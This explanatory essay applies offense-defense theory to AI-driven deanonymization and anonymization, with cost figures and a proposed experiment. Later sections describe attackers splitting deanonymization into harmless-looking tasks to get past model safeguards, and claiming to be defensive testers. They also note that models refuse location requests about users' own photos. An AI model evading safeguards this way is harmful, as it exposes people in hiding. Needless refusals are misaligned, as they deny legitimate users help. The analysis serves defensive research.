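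Planted clues should last longer because they don't depend on how one model processes images. But a later model may be better at detecting that a sign doesn't match the buildings around it. The protection would then shrink toward what removing clues alone provides. An attacker can't recover a deleted clue unless it remains in another copy of the picture or in someone else's post.

The attacker's outside knowledge also grows. Suppose an anonymized post mentions finishing a charity run dressed as a lobster. On the day it appears, no search can connect the costume to anyone. A month later, the organizers publish their photographs with names, and an attacker can identify the author from the same post. Testing the draft against every existing model wouldn't have revealed this risk, because the photographs weren't yet public.

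Models that can run such attacks also become harder to control as they spread. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less. If that continues, attacks that commercial providers block today will soon run on home computers.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is also falling. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had been falling about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates vary widely with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of about 3-fold and 25-fold on two sets of math problems, and of 10-fold to 1,000-fold in the price of tokens at a fixed level of performance.

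Lermen and colleagues paid at most $4 to investigate a profile. If the price of deanonymization fell at the 13-fold annual rate, that would drop to about 31 cents after one year and 2 cents after two. An attacker could then afford to search the old posts of people who weren't worth $4 to identify. Cheaper reasoning wouldn't reveal anything in a post that has no clues left. But many people relied on the cost of an investigation instead of removing the clues, and their old posts would lose that protection even if attacks didn't improve.

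## How the balance should be measured and who bears the cost

Whether an investigation that costs a few cents favors attackers depends on what the defense costs, and on whether cost is the right thing to compare. Security scholars have argued over similar questions for decades. In 1984, the political scientist Jack Levy pointed out that writers used the term "offense-defense balance" for several things: how easily an army can take territory, what kinds of weapons exist, how much an attacker must spend to overcome a defense, and how much a state gains by striking first. A new weapon might reward whoever strikes first without making territory any easier to take, so a finding about one sense of the term may not hold for another.

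Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, describes a broader definition by Stephen Van Evera that combines technology, military doctrine, geography, alliances and the popularity of governments into one estimate of how feasible conquest is. Richard Betts called the result a "gross megavariable". Critics objected that a measure containing nearly everything that makes war likely can't explain why war is likely.

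Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, measure the balance by dividing what the attacker must spend on forces to take territory by what the defender has spent. They assume that both states choose the best forces and strategies available to them, so poor military decisions don't affect the measurement. Their ratio is the inverse of the ratio-for-success that Garfinkel and Dafoe later used, so a higher number means that attacking is harder.

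Critics also doubted that anyone could measure such a ratio, because the outcomes of wars are uncertain. Glaser and Kaufmann reply that the critics exaggerate the difficulty, since military analysts already make similar estimates when they judge whether one state could invade another. *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory* (Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, 1998) continued the argument in letters. Lynn-Jones reports that some critics thought the ratio ignored how the two sides' choices interact and confused the balance with power and skill.

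Uncertainty is a weaker objection in privacy research than in the study of war, because researchers can rerun an attack on 500 photographs, which they can't do with a war. The other objections apply to privacy research more easily.

Lynn-Jones thinks scholars should give up on a single definition and choose whichever one suits their question. To isolate the effect of technology, Lynn-Jones imagines a yearly exercise at a US Army training center. The defending commander gets a fixed sum to spend on any conventional weapons at current prices. The attacking commander gets more and more money until the attackers win, say, 90% of the time. The amount the attackers need would work like a consumer price index, which shows a trend even though most people don't regularly buy the goods in its basket.

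In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) prefers to ask which way AI shifts the balance and doubts that it is useful to ask which side is ahead. The balance could refer to spending, damage, coercion or even the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords, and defenders will want to improve their position whichever side is ahead. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the question of whether more reasoning favors attackers or defenders, because that question is already about a shift. But the direction of a shift can also depend on what researchers measure.

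### What the privacy experiments count

Two attacks can rank in opposite orders when measured in tokens and in dollars. In *Not Where You Think*, locating the photographs with GPT-5-mini used more than twice as many tokens as with Gemini 3 Flash (about 23.6 million versus 10.4 million) but cost a third less ($64 versus $95).

Token counts and dollar costs are even less closely related for someone who runs a model at home. Duan and colleagues ran their anonymizer on a single graphics card, so the extra tokens for their checking step would add to the user's electricity use and waiting time but incur no fees. Dollar figures also depend on what they include. Lohn notes that cost estimates for offensive cyber operations vary by six orders of magnitude.

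Success is just as hard to define. Most of the experiments count correctly guessed traits or names, but people mainly care about harm. A benchmark may give the same credit for naming the city of someone who often mentions it as for finding the address of someone in hiding, though the first does little damage and the second could get the person killed.

Even for a single trait, how well a defense appears to work depends on the threshold for a successful inference. In *Not Where You Think*, the stronger defense eliminated 85% of Gemini's guesses that fell within 1 km of the true location, but only about a third of those within 2,500 km. It would therefore help someone avoiding a stalker much more than a dissident pretending to have left the continent.

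Glaser and Kaufmann's assumption that both sides play their best strategy is probably the hardest for an experiment to meet. An attacker who uses the same prompt before and after the defense isn't adapting to it. *Not Where You Think* tested several attacks by people who knew how the defense worked, and by Glaser and Kaufmann's standard only the strongest counts. Even that attack gives only a lower bound on how well an attacker could do, because someone may think of a better one.

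Testing a defense against a fixed attacker can be misleading. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) shows this for a different kind of defense, one against distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. The defense alters the outputs to make them worse training material. When the attacker made twice as many queries as there were prompts in the dataset, the copied model recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the defense's three mildest settings, where the outputs stay most useful to ordinary customers. The paper also points out that an attacker has no reason to accept a stricter query limit than those customers do.

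The critics' point about interaction applies here too. A false street sign may fool an attacker who trusts signs, but it gives an attacker who looks for contradictions a reason to keep investigating. How hard a defense is to beat therefore depends on the attacker it faces, so testing a single pairing can't measure the overall balance.

A model used to judge whether a secret leaked may miss more leaks in long responses, as Claude Opus seemed to do with DeepSeek-R1 in the tests by Ahrend and colleagues. Suppose a guard leaks a secret in half of its traces at every reasoning budget, and the judge catches 90% of the leaks in short traces but 60% in long ones. Measured leakage would fall from 45% to 30%, and reasoning would appear to protect the secret even though the actual rate stayed at 50%. Researchers can avoid this by planting secrets that ordinary software can find when the model repeats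 them word for word, and by having people check a sample of the remaining responses.

Most studies report utility without holding it fixed. In *Not Where You Think*, Gemini's edited photographs scored 0.979 for similarity in content to the originals, and Qwen's scored 0.885. The Gemini defense also hid locations better, so it did better on both measures. The extra rounds of rewriting in Kim and colleagues' experiments are harder to judge because they lowered both the attacker's accuracy and the text's utility. Since utility wasn't held fixed, we can't tell how much of the privacy gain came from better editing and how much from cutting more.

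Lynn-Jones excludes nuclear weapons from the imagined army exercise because they might give the defender an absolute advantage. Deleting the whole post would give an author the same advantage. Requiring the post to keep a minimum level of utility rules out deletion.

### What it costs to locate and protect a photograph

*Not Where You Think* reports what attackers and defenders each spent on the same 525 photographs. The table divides each total by 525 to give a figure per photograph.

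| Task | Total | Per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with Gemini 3 Flash | $95.38 | $0.182 |
| Attack with GPT-5-mini | $64.46 | $0.123 |
| Defense with Gemini 3 Flash | $33.88 | $0.065 |
| Defense with Qwen3-VL 30B, run locally | $16.87 | $0.032 |

The paper itself reports attack costs of $0.173 and $0.117 per photograph. Both figures are consistent with dividing total costs by 550, which is the number of web searches in the Gemini attack, not the number of photographs. The last row includes only the image editor's fee, not the cost of the user's own hardware and electricity.

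With Gemini on both sides, protecting a photograph costs about a third as much as trying to locate it. But suppose people protect 1,000 photographs because they don't know which ones an attacker will choose, and attackers try to locate only ten. The defense then costs $64.53 and the attacks cost $1.82, so the defenders spend about 35 times as much. More generally, if attackers try a share $s$ of the protected photographs once each, then

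$$\frac{\text{defenders' spending}}{\text{attackers' spending}} \approx \frac{0.355}{s}$$

The two sides spend the same when attackers try about 355 of the 1,000.

Both ratios are correct. The one-third figure applies to someone who expects an attack on a particular photograph, such as a woman posting a picture from her new flat while a violent ex-partner is looking for her. The 35-fold figure applies to someone protecting a whole population of photographs from attackers who pick their targets. The ratios differ because these attackers can choose, and they would still differ if neither side's model could reason at all.

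Glaser and Kaufmann's definition of the balance depends on what an attacker would have to spend to succeed, so neither ratio measures it. The Gemini attack cost 18 cents per photograph and usually failed against the Gemini defense. Nobody knows what it would have cost to succeed as often as before, or whether any amount would have been enough.

The attacker's cost per success is a slightly better measure. Without a defense, Gemini placed 135 photographs within 1 km of their true location, at about 71 cents each. Against the Gemini defense, it placed 20, at $4.77 each if the attack costs the same on an edited photograph. So 6.5 cents' worth of defense makes a success nearly seven times as expensive for an attacker who will accept any target. A stalker with one target can't count on succeeding for $4.77, because repeating the attack on the same photograph may keep producing the same wrong location.

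Comparing the two sides' costs also doesn't show whether the money was well spent. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton argues that any measurement has to include an operation's value as well as its cost to both sides. Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center based on the article concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and was relatively ineffective. If it had stopped the nuclear program, the attackers might have thought the same cost worthwhile.

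The same reasoning affects how to interpret the 35-fold ratio. If attackers try ten of 1,000 photographs, the Gemini defense would prevent about 2.2 discoveries within 1 km. Protecting all 1,000 costs $64.53, or about $29 per discovery prevented. That is well worth paying if the photographs show people's homes, but not if they show picnics in a public park. If attackers try only one photograph in 10,000, the cost per discovery prevented rises to about $2,900.

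These figures leave out people's time. Producing a protected photograph takes an average of 36 seconds with Gemini and 55 seconds with Qwen. A computer can do that unattended, but the owner may want to check the changes. Checking 1,000 photographs for 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours, which at $20 an hour comes to $167, more than twice the computing bill. If computing gets cheaper for both sides, checking will make up a growing share of a defense's cost.

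### Who can pay

People could reduce the burden of protecting their posts by protecting only those that reveal personal traits, but they are bad at recognizing which ones do. *Beyond PII* (2025) asked people which traits a language model could infer from a set of texts. Only 8% identified all four inferable traits, and 14% identified none. About two-thirds noticed when a text revealed location, compared with 21% for occupation. Participants were better at ruling out traits that a model could not infer.

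Someone who can't tell which posts are risky has to protect everything or accept that some risky posts will go unprotected. Software could help by identifying the risky ones. *Not Where You Think* suggests a small model on the user's phone that flags risky photographs and leaves the decision to the user. Lohn notes that individuals rarely run sophisticated security scans but may use automatic tools that run unnoticed in the background.

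Platforms could also organize and pay for the defense on behalf of the people under attack. Protecting 100 million photographs a day at 6.5 cents each would cost about $2.4 billion a year. Protecting only the riskiest 1% would cost about $24 million, plus the cost of finding them. A platform would have little reason to spend even that much if its users bear the harm. Many users would also object to having their holiday photographs altered to look as if they were taken somewhere else.

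Organizations that hold other people's data have a similar incentive problem. Murphy and Stone doubt that most defenders, apart from a few leading technology companies, will invest enough. They worry about what they call trailing-edge organizations, which rely on old software and understaffed security teams. In the UK government survey they cite, only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, and only 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. Many of these businesses, like many pseudonymous users, have got by because attackers didn't find them worth the trouble.

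Equifax, the American credit agency, is their most striking example. In March 2017, the makers of software that Equifax used announced a serious vulnerability in it. Equifax patched its systems within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it that May, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice. They stole the records of about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had not carried out the recommendations.

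A larger reasoning budget might not have helped Equifax, which already knew about the vulnerability and had instructions to fix it. An organization that deploys a guard and never updates its disclosure rules could fail in the same way, however long the guard reasons about each request. Murphy and Stone add that companies rarely have to pay for the harm a breach does to their customers, so even a well-informed company may choose to spend too little on security.

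The Belfer Center brief generalizes from cases like this, attributing the apparent advantage of offense in cyberspace mainly to attackers' relatively simple goals and defenders' poor management. Glaser and Kaufmann would exclude poor management from the balance, because they assume each side does the best it can. Stephen Biddle, whose work Lynn-Jones also discusses, would treat management as central, because he thinks how well armies use their forces decides battles more than technology does.

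This disagreement matters for privacy because reasoning could favor defenders who use it well while most people remain easy targets. A test with expert defenders would measure how much protection the technology makes possible, while one with default settings and ordinary users would measure how much of that protection reaches people. The first test could easily find that defenders have the advantage while the second finds that attackers do.

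### The missing experiment

Lynn-Jones's army exercise is a good starting point for an experiment on reasoning budgets, but privacy researchers would need to repeat it at several defensive budgets. No published privacy study seems to have done this. Outside privacy, McDonald and colleagues come close in their work with altered images by counting the steps an attacker needs at several levels of the defending model's computation. The distillation study similarly tests attackers with one to four times the basic number of queries against defenses of different strengths.

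For text, the experiment could work as follows.

1. Researchers collect 400 texts by consenting authors whose cities they know. The texts should be newer than the models' training data.
2. An anonymizer rewrites each text at five reasoning budgets, from 1,000 tokens to 16,000, doubling each time. Practice attacks on its own drafts count toward the budget.
3. Human readers check that each rewrite keeps a fixed share of the points its author wanted to make. The anonymizer has to redo any that fall short, within the same budget.
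4. Attackers who know how the anonymizer works try to name the city at seven budgets, from 1,000 tokens to 64,000. They may develop several strategies on a separate set of texts, and the best one at each budget counts.
5. The researchers record tokens, fees, waiting time and human labor for both sides.

Both sides should use the same model at first, so that only their reasoning budgets differ. But a model attacking its own rewrites may miss the same clues it missed when anonymizing, which would make the defense look stronger than it is. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with an attacker from a different model family. They should also run it with and without web search. If the attack tries to name people instead of cities, some of the texts should be by people who aren't among the candidates, to show whether reasoning helps the attacker decline to guess when no candidate fits.

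With 400 texts, the margin of error around a 50% success rate is about five percentage points. Five defensive budgets and seven attacking ones make 35 combinations, so testing every text under each would take 14,000 attacks. The Gemini attack on photographs cost an average of 18 cents, and at that price the attacks would cost about $2,500. The 2,000 rewrites would add very little. The largest budgets would probably cost more than that average, and paying human readers would add to the total, but a university laboratory could afford it.

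The researchers would then work out how much reasoning the attacker needs to reach a 50% success rate against each rewrite, or a lower rate if the attacker can't reach 50%. The table shows how they could interpret the results.

| When the anonymizer's budget doubles | What the result would support |
|---|---|
| The attacker needs less than twice as much, at every level | Reasoning favors attackers |
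| The attacker needs more than twice as much, at every level | Reasoning favors anonymizers |
| The attacker needs less than twice as much at small budgets and more than twice as much at large ones | The advantage changes with the level of investment |
| Attackers without web search gain nothing from larger budgets | Further reasoning alone can't undo a finished defense |

The ratio could mislead on its own. If the anonymizer's extra reasoning had no effect, the attacker would need the same budget as before, so doubling the anonymizer's budget would double the ratio-for-success. This would look like strong evidence that reasoning helps attackers, when it would only show that reasoning doesn't help the anonymizer. Publishing the success rate for all 35 combinations would distinguish these two cases, and publishing the costs would show whether the result holds in dollars as well as tokens.

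A guard needs a slightly different test, because its attackers mostly use their resources to make requests. The researchers would test the guard at several reasoning budgets and count how many attempts an attacker needs to extract a secret at each, while requiring the guard to keep sharing the information it should. If the case for guards is right, the number of attempts will grow faster than the guard's budget. Counting secrets revealed in the reasoning trace as well as in the answer would test the objection that reasoning exposes what the guard is protecting. If that objection is right, the attacker should need fewer attempts as the budget grows, at least when the trace is visible.

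## Whether attacking and defending uses can be told apart

Even if those experiments showed that reasoning favors defenders, AI companies would still have to decide whom to serve, because a model that finds the clues in an author's draft can also find them in a stranger's posts. Security scholars treat whom to serve and which side has the advantage as separate questions.

The political scientist Robert Jervis discussed the distinction between attacking and defending uses in a 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbors can't be sure of its reasons, and everyone may end up less secure. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance and on distinguishability, meaning whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also allow it to attack. If they don't, peaceful states can recognize each other by what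 they buy, get some warning when a neighbor prepares to attack, and agree to ban offensive weapons.

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first pays | The dilemma remains, but states can often be secure at the same time |
| **Attack and defense look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is still possible, usually with some warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons |

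Jervis thought that most of history fell in the top right. In Europe before 1914, trenches and machine guns strongly favored defenders, but leaders believed that attackers had the advantage, so the situation resembled the top left. If they had understood the defenders' advantage, they could have had the safest situation of the four.

The comparison with privacy is imperfect because an author who deletes a mention of the noon gun threatens nobody, so authors and stalkers don't frighten each other into arming. The companies that develop and supply the models face the dilemma instead. Unless they can tell the uses apart, every better model is available to both sides, and refusing attackers means refusing defenders too. Being able to tell them apart would let companies serve only defenders, even where attackers would otherwise have the advantage.

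### Sorting weapons by the difference they make

Most weapons serve both purposes. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Some scholars hoped to class weapons that add mobility as offensive and those that add firepower as defensive. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) summarizes Keir Lieber's reply that attackers and defenders each need both. Defenders have to move troops to threatened points, and attackers have to shell the defenses in their way.

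Jervis accepted that few weapons are useful only for attack or only for defense, and compared how much difference each weapon makes to the two. French tanks, properly used, could have stopped the German invasion of 1940, but France wouldn't have needed them if Germany had had none. Germany needed tanks to break through whether or not France had any. Lynn-Jones's example, military bridging equipment, is more one-sided because it is mainly useful for crossing rivers inside enemy territory.

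Privacy inference is an offensive ability by Jervis's test, because attackers would want it even if nobody anonymized anything, while writers would have no reason to search their drafts for clues if nobody tried to infer where strangers live. The test doesn't show which side gains more once both have the ability. In the toy model of a text with ten clues, giving both sides a better clue-finder helps attackers while both are weak and defenders once both are strong. Glaser and Kaufmann similarly hold that analysts can measure the offense-defense balance even when they can't tell offensive from defensive weapons.

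Blagden doubts that being able to tell offensive forces from defensive ones offers a reliable way out of the dilemma. An aggressor can choose forces that look defensive to deceive its neighbors, and a state that is peaceful now may change its mind later. Even a fortress frees troops to attack somewhere else. Lynn-Jones adds that it is unclear whether any state has ever succeeded in showing peaceful intent through a defensive posture. A Cato Institute commentary goes further, calling the distinction "entirely empty" in cyberspace, partly because American strategy treats operations inside other countries' networks as defense.

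Privacy tools can likewise help people who mean harm. Someone who sends anonymous threats can use an anonymizer to avoid being caught, and the person receiving the threats may want to deanonymize the sender. Even a provider that could perfectly tell attackers from defenders would therefore not know which users mean harm.

But Blagden also cites Shiping Tang's argument that the way an army deploys a weapon reveals a good deal about the army's purpose, even if the weapon itself reveals nothing. For privacy, this means that it may be possible to classify particular requests or customers as attacking or defending even if the model they use can't be classified.

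### The same ability finds and removes a clue

Some privacy defenses are easy to tell apart from attacks, but so far the easiest to distinguish have protected people least. Presidio's pattern matching, for example, would teach an attacker very little, but it is a weaker defense. The anonymizers that protect people better contain a working attacker.

Training a model to be worse at inference would therefore weaken the better anonymizers along with the attackers. A developer could instead limit what the tool reveals. For example, an anonymizer could return the rewritten post without telling the user which city it had guessed, so that it would still protect the post but be less useful to an attacker.

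This would help only a little, because an attacker could paste in a stranger's post and compare it with the rewrite. The changed words would show where the clues were. The attacker would still have to infer the answer from those clues, but finding them this way would save some of the work.

Web search seems to favor attackers, who depend on it to turn a description into a name, while a simple anonymizer can rewrite a post without it. But Li, Wen and Li's anonymizer protected people much better when a web-searching model helped choose which traits to hide. A provider that blocked all searches about people would take this defense away from its customers.

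### Requests that look the same

An anonymizer begins by asking a model what a text reveals about its author, the same question an attacker asks. If the two requests and their contexts are identical, the model cannot tell which one it has received, however long it reasons.

Longer reasoning could still help when the context contains some evidence of the user's intent, such as when a user asks for a woman's address and mentions that she has blocked him. But in the closest experiment, a test of reworded harmful requests by Zaremba and colleagues, more reasoning barely helped the models refuse. That test covered harmful requests in general, not requests to identify people.

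Reasoning may make a model less likely to refuse. When Luo and colleagues told models to list the clues first, the models answered most of the location requests they had previously declined. GPT-5 also answered more such requests at higher reasoning effort. Neither result shows that the models judged the user's purpose better or worse, since they may have answered only because they had already started the task.

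Refusals also vary between models in ways that users' intentions cannot explain. In the test by Luo and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o declined most location requests, while its GPT-4.1 answered most of them for the same photographs. A company's published rules are therefore a poor guide to what each model will do. In the tests by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 both linked most of the anonymous records to named ones when the researchers asked for this directly.

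Refusing location requests can also deny help to the people it is meant to protect. Luo and colleagues had taken the photographs in their test themselves, so every refusal went to someone asking about their own picture, though the models had no way to check whose picture it was.

Refusals could also make an anonymizer stop too early. The adversarial procedure stops when its attacker can't infer anything more. If the model refuses to guess and the software records this as "no guess", it will report that the post is safe when it may not be. Developers can avoid this by treating a refusal as an error, but an author who questions a chatbot directly might still take a refusal to mean that nothing can be inferred.

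### Attacks made of ordinary tasks

Each step of the attack by Lermen and colleagues is a task that customers routinely request. Companies summarize profiles to screen job applicants, search for similar documents, and rank the results. An attacker can also run each step on a different company's model, so that no provider sees the whole attack.

Attackers may not need to disguise what they are doing. Tianshi Li identified six of 24 scientists in Anthropic's interviews by dividing the work into harmless-looking pieces to get past the models' safeguards. Lermen and colleagues later gave their agent the whole task on the same set of interviews, and it identified nine of 33, about the same rate. In 22 cases the agent named nobody, either because it refused or because it abstained. The researchers report refusals and abstentions together, so the result doesn't show how often a safeguard stopped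 the attack and how often the agent lacked evidence.

A provider has a better chance of recognizing an attack by looking at many requests together. Lermen and colleagues mention two examples from Anthropic. In one, a model summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries, which can expose a pattern that no single interaction shows. The other is Anthropic's November 2025 account of a cyberespionage campaign in which the attackers split their operation into small tasks and told the model that they were doing defensive security testing. Through monitoring, Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign, but only after the attacks had begun. The cover story shows how easily an attacker can claim to be a defender.

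Unmasking a pseudonymous account also leaves less evidence than breaking into a network. An attacker with a single target might need only one session. By the time a monitor notices, the attacker has the name, so closing the attacker's account comes too late to prevent the identification.

A monitor would also wrongly flag many innocent users. Suppose a provider receives a million requests to analyze personal text, and one in a thousand comes from an attacker. A monitor that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will produce 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so about one flag in twelve will be correct. Attackers face the same problem in mass deanonymization when few of their targets have a match.

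According to *Dual Use Deception* (2023), an article on arms control, states that want to limit a technology whose uses look alike have to detect more, through either better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. For an AI company, a more intrusive inspection means reading more of what its customers write. People who want to anonymize a text send it because it contains something they want to hide, so closer monitoring to find attackers would expose the defenders' secrets.

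The article also considers how widely a technology is used across the economy. Governments can restrict a niche weapon without much disruption, but summarizing and searching are among the most common uses of language models. A restriction broad enough to stop every deanonymization pipeline would interfere with a lot of ordinary work.

Technology can also make purposes easier to see. In 2019, the political scientist Tristan Volpe applied Jervis's idea to 3D printing in nuclear programs. Inspectors can learn something about a conventional factory's purpose from its molds and special tools, but they can learn less from a 3D printer. But printers can record what they make, and a peaceful program could share these records to prove that it isn't building weapons. Volpe argued that this signal works only if a weapons program would find it too difficult or costly to imitate.

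Like the printer, a hosted language model can do almost anything, and its provider can record what it does. The records are less useful for proving good intentions, though, because an attacker posing as an author checking a draft can produce the same log.

### Who is asking, and about whom

The remaining evidence concerns the person making the request. Attackers and defenders might be told apart by who owns the text, whether the people it describes have consented, and how many people it describes. The table compares four cases.

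| Who runs the analysis | Whose text | Consent | Number of people | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An author checking a draft | Their own | Yes | One | Defense |
| A stalker studying a victim's posts | Someone else's | No | One | Attack |
| Researchers testing interviews before publishing them | Other people's | Yes | Hundreds | Defense |
| A government unmasking its critics | Other people's | No | Hundreds | Attack |

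Scale doesn't separate the attackers from the defenders. A limit on large jobs would stop the government and the researchers but not the stalker. Ownership separates the author from the stalker but groups the researchers with the government. This matters because Lermen and colleagues recommend testing data before release as one defensive use, and such testing requires running a realistic attack on many people.

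Judging by consent classifies all four cases correctly, but a stalker can type "this is my own post" as easily as the author can. By Volpe's standard, that makes the statement useless as a signal.

Some signs of defensive use are harder to fake. A platform can limit the tool to posts from the user's logged-in account. It can also build the tool into the window where people draft new posts. A stalker could paste a victim's old post into that window, but the platform could compare the text with public posts and decline to analyze a match. Rewording the post would defeat a simple comparison, though it might also remove some of the clues about the victim.

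None of this works well against attackers close to the victim, who already know the most about their target. An abusive partner may know the victim's password or have private messages that have never appeared online.

Oversight and the choice of targets distinguished Lermen and colleagues' deanonymization research from an attack, since the software was the same as an attacker's. ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the work, and the researchers avoided attacking truly pseudonymous Hacker News and Reddit accounts and named nobody in their paper. They also withheld the agent, its exact prompts and their processed data. That probably gives limited protection, because they say the agent needed little more than a profile summary and a request to find the person.

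### Limits that don't depend on intent

Since users' purposes are so hard to determine, platforms and providers could instead restrict what attackers need most. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast outsiders can retrieve user data, detecting automated scraping and restricting bulk exports. They say only that these steps may reduce the severity of attacks, but their results give some idea of when such limits would matter.

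An attacker who has someone's LinkedIn profile may want to find that person's Hacker News account. With all 89,000 candidate accounts, the attack found 55% of its targets at 90% precision. If a download limit allowed the attacker to collect only 1,000 accounts, chosen at random, the right account would be among them about 1.1% of the time. Even if the attack then identified 68% of the accounts that were present, its success rate with a pool of 1,000, it would find fewer than 1% of its targets. Its precision would also fall sharply, because almost none of the targets would have a match in the pool.

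This calculation makes assumptions that favor the defense. An attacker who knows that the target works on databases could collect only the accounts that discuss databases. An attacker with a hundred accounts of their own could collect a hundred times as much. Copies made before the limit took effect would also remain available.

A download limit also does nothing against the web-searching agent, which starts from one person's posts and searches the open web for a name. The limit would make mass unmasking slower and more expensive, but a stalker with a single target might never reach it. Limits on model queries have the same weakness. In some cases, defenders would also reach them before attackers, since an anonymizer that attacks its own drafts over several rounds can send more requests about one post than an attacker would.

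Verified access would let approved organizations run realistic attacks that the provider refuses to run for everyone else. This would work well for the researchers in the table, who can show a consent form and answer to an ethics board, but poorly for individuals. A whistleblower who wants to check whether a post reveals their identity would first have to tell an AI company who they are. The company could avoid this problem by asking people to prove that they control a pseudonymous account instead of asking for a legal name, but it would still see their drafts.

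Jervis classed forces that can fight only on their own territory as defensive, whatever weapons they carry. An anonymizer on the writer's own device could be similarly restricted to new drafts in a posting app. Running it there would also spare the writer from explaining anything to a provider. The small model that Kim and colleagues trained can already do part of this job, but the untrained small models that Grötzner and Tippe tried failed at a broader version of it.

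Attackers can run open models locally too, and nobody can restrict those models to working on drafts. But defenders who work locally don't need a provider to recognize them as defenders. If good local anonymizers were common, a provider could refuse identity and location requests more strictly, because each mistaken refusal would do less harm. The stricter refusals would still harm authors whose phones can't run a capable model and people who need web search to find out what strangers could learn about them.
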